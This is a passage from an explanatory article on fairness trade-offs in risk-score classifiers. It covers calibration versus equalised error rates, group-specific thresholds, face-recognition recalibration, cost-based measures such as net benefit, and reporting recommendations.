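If two groups have the same precision but different prevalence, they can't also have both the same false positive rate and the same sensitivity. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal precision and sensitivity, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

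Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result that doesn't involve a threshold. They ask for scores that are calibrated within each group, and for positives to have the same average score in both groups, and negatives too. Call these averages x₁ for positives and x₀ for negatives. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its prevalence:

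p × x₁ + (1 − p) × x₀ = p

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = x₀ / (1 − x₁)

If x₁ and x₀ are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the prevalence must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x₁ is 1 and x₀ is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the conditions hold approximately, either the two groups have nearly equal prevalence or prediction is nearly perfect.

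Moving the shared threshold doesn't resolve the conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with calibrated scores and prevalences of 50% and 30%, and finds a gap in error rates across the whole range of thresholds. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of a commercial early-warning system, finds that tuning one threshold for everyone does little to improve fairness.

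### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose keeping the scores and giving each group its own threshold. Their stricter standard, equalised odds, requires the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in every group. A weaker one, equal opportunity, applies only to people with the favourable outcome. For example, borrowers who would repay a loan should be equally likely to get one whatever their group.

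Two thresholds are enough for equal opportunity if the scores are continuous. Equalised odds may also require some decisions to be random, because two groups' ROC curves may not meet at any useful point. In the example above, the rule with the fewest errors works like this:

- In group A, it flags a random 66% of the people who score 0.7 and nobody else.
- In group B, it flags everyone who scores 0.7 and a random one in six of those who score 0.2.

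Both groups then have a sensitivity of 56% and a false positive rate of 24%. But the number of errors among the 2,000 people rises from 480 to 641, and precision is no longer equal (70% in group A and 50% in group B). Some people in group B with a 20% risk are flagged, while some in group A with a 70% risk are not.

One objection to group-specific thresholds is that they treat people unequally. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes this as a conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals, but accepts that some policy goals, such as wider access to education, may justify different thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision-makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. They point out that a false positive rate averages over all negatives, including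 those far from the threshold, so two groups can have different error rates even if people of equal risk always get the same decision.

Their position still allows the use of group membership. Women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex can overestimate women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for this reason. If every woman's logit is too high by 1, raising the women's threshold by 1 logit gives the same decisions as correcting their scores. The separate thresholds treat women and men with the same score differently so that those with the same risk are treated alike. Using a separate threshold to correct a measurement error is much easier to defend than using one to equalise error rates when the scores are already right.

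Hardt and colleagues reply that equalised odds moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. It also gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data, because the group with the worst predictions limits performance for everyone. Calibration is a weak safeguard. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves give the example of a bank that bases its scores only on neighbourhood and ignores each applicant's income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated for every group while it refuses loans to creditworthy people in poor areas. Labels can be biased too. If police arrest Black people more often than White people for the same offence, a model trained on arrests will overstate Black people's risk, and recalibrating on arrests won't help.

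Scores, outcomes and group labels aren't enough on their own to decide whether to refit a threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases in which these data look identical. In one, the best score relies on group membership or a stand-in for it, while in the other it relies on something like income, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Telling the cases apart requires knowing where the score comes from.

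Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when groups' data differ, a system that passes any finite list of fairness tests will still fail some other test. The theorem doesn't imply that the failed test matters in practice, so someone still has to decide which errors do the most harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look, while equal false positive rates may matter most for detention. Calibration matters most for a score that a doctor reads as a probability.

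### When group labels are missing

A system can use a separate threshold for each group only if it knows which group each person belongs to. Face recognition systems often don't. They turn two photographs into lists of numbers and accept a match if the lists are similar enough. In *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, Brown and Russell (2026) show that the same similarity can correspond to different probabilities of a match in different groups. When they recalibrated one network's scores the same way for everyone, the resulting probabilities were too high for Asian faces and too low for White faces.

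Their method recalibrates each pair using both its similarity and its position among other faces. This position carries some information about the group, so the method needs no group labels. Unlike a new threshold, it can also change the ranking. They tested it on nine combinations of network and dataset, measuring the share of true matches accepted when one in 1,000 false matches is accepted. For a network called ArcFace R100 on a dataset with four ethnic groups, the results were:

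| Method | Needs group labels in use? | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 61.7% |
| Separate thresholds | Yes | 63.9% |
| New method, linear version | No | 63.7% |
| New method, density version | No | 64.9% |
| FairCal, an older method that groups similar faces | No | 65.9% |

Compared with no correction, the linear version improved overall accuracy in only five of the nine combinations, and a version with a small neural network reduced it in all nine. FairCal improved it in eight. However, Brown and Russell also report that their method often improved results for the worst-served group. They prefer to measure that group's results rather than the gap between groups, because a developer can close a gap by making the system worse for the group it serves best.

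Even when the labels exist, separate thresholds may change little. In *Fairness Theatre*, separate recalibrations gave well-represented groups almost the same decisions as one recalibration for everyone. Small groups could benefit more, but they have the fewest cases for fitting a threshold.

Group thresholds can be locked as well. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) compares six ways of setting thresholds for software that detects fake speech. Several use separate thresholds for men and women, for example to equalise false positive rates or the share of recordings flagged. The researchers set every threshold on development data and apply it unchanged to the test data.

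### Measures that include costs

F1 and AUROC don't measure the consequences of errors in a particular setting. Bertolaccini and colleagues argue that for lung nodules, the choice of threshold matters more than a small difference in AUROC. A missed cancer delays diagnosis, while a false alarm can lead to more scans, a biopsy or surgery.

Net benefit includes these costs by subtracting false positives from true positives, with a weight that depends on the threshold probability t from the cost rule:

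net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The classifier in the very first example, with 16 true positives and 8 false positives among 100 cases, has the same F1 whatever the costs, but its net benefit depends on them:

| Cost of a missed case | t | Classifier | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 0.5 | 0.08 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Nine times a false alarm | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0 |

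*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* extends net benefit to a site with a different prevalence. The method reweights the test cases to match the site's prevalence, as for a stratified sample, and corrects the scores for that prevalence before applying the threshold. This assumes that only the prevalence differs.

Langseth and colleagues recommend measures such as log loss, which need no threshold. These measures reward good probabilities, but each is equivalent to an average of cost-weighted errors over all thresholds. A hospital that would never use a threshold above 0.3 would still judge models partly on how they perform at 0.8. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* therefore proposes a version of log loss that averages only over a range of prevalences users consider plausible, with costs they choose.

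People may not agree on the costs, which is the main difficulty with all these cost-based measures. Lu and colleagues found no established threshold for acting on their septic shock predictions, so they calculated net benefit at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 and called these values illustrative. Using F1 instead doesn't avoid the problem, because maximising it also implies a cost ratio that nobody has chosen.

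### What to report

A study that tests a classifier on new sites or groups can answer both the locked and the refitted question by reporting the following for each one:

| Result | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Number of cases and prevalence | Whether precision and F1 are comparable with those elsewhere |
| AUROC | How well the scores rank cases within the group |
| Brier score or log loss | How good the probabilities are |
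| Performance at 0.5 | What a user gets from the default |
| Performance at the threshold chosen on source data | What a user gets from the system as shipped |
| Performance at a threshold refitted on k labels, over repeated draws | What a site can expect after labelling k cases |
| Performance at the oracle threshold | The most that any threshold could achieve |
| Performance if everything is flagged | What a user could get without a classifier |
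| Net benefit at a few stated cost ratios | Whether the decisions are worth having |

Performance here means sensitivity, specificity, precision and F1. The oracle threshold should maximise the same measure as the refitted one.

If the oracle threshold does much better than the source threshold and the refitted threshold comes close to the oracle, the source threshold was the main problem and k labels are enough to fix it. If even the oracle threshold does little better than flagging everything, the site needs a better classifier or a measure better suited to its purpose. If the source threshold already does nearly as well as the oracle, refitting can improve results only slightly.

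For the refitted row, researchers should state k, the sampling method and the measure they maximise before seeing any results. They also need a rule for draws that contain only one class, such as keeping the source threshold. Cases from the same patient or video should all go in either the calibration set or the test set. If researchers refit the threshold for one model in a comparison, they should do it the same way for every other model, including the baseline.

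A site refits only once, so the average over repeated draws is not enough. Langseth and colleagues similarly distinguish a confidence interval for the average gain from a wider prediction interval for a single use. In their regression tests, most of the confidence intervals excluded zero, but all of the prediction intervals included it. The refitted row should therefore include the range that covers, say, 95% of the draws, and the share of draws in which refitting did worse than the source threshold.

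Comparisons between groups also need results at more than one threshold. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether a fairness conclusion at one threshold holds at others, and treats calibration within each group as a separate check. Very small groups may have too few samples to estimate any of these figures reliably. Lu and colleagues reported separate results only for hospitals with at least 20 patients, including at least five in each outcome class. That minimum is enough for a rough AUROC but too small to refit a threshold reliably.
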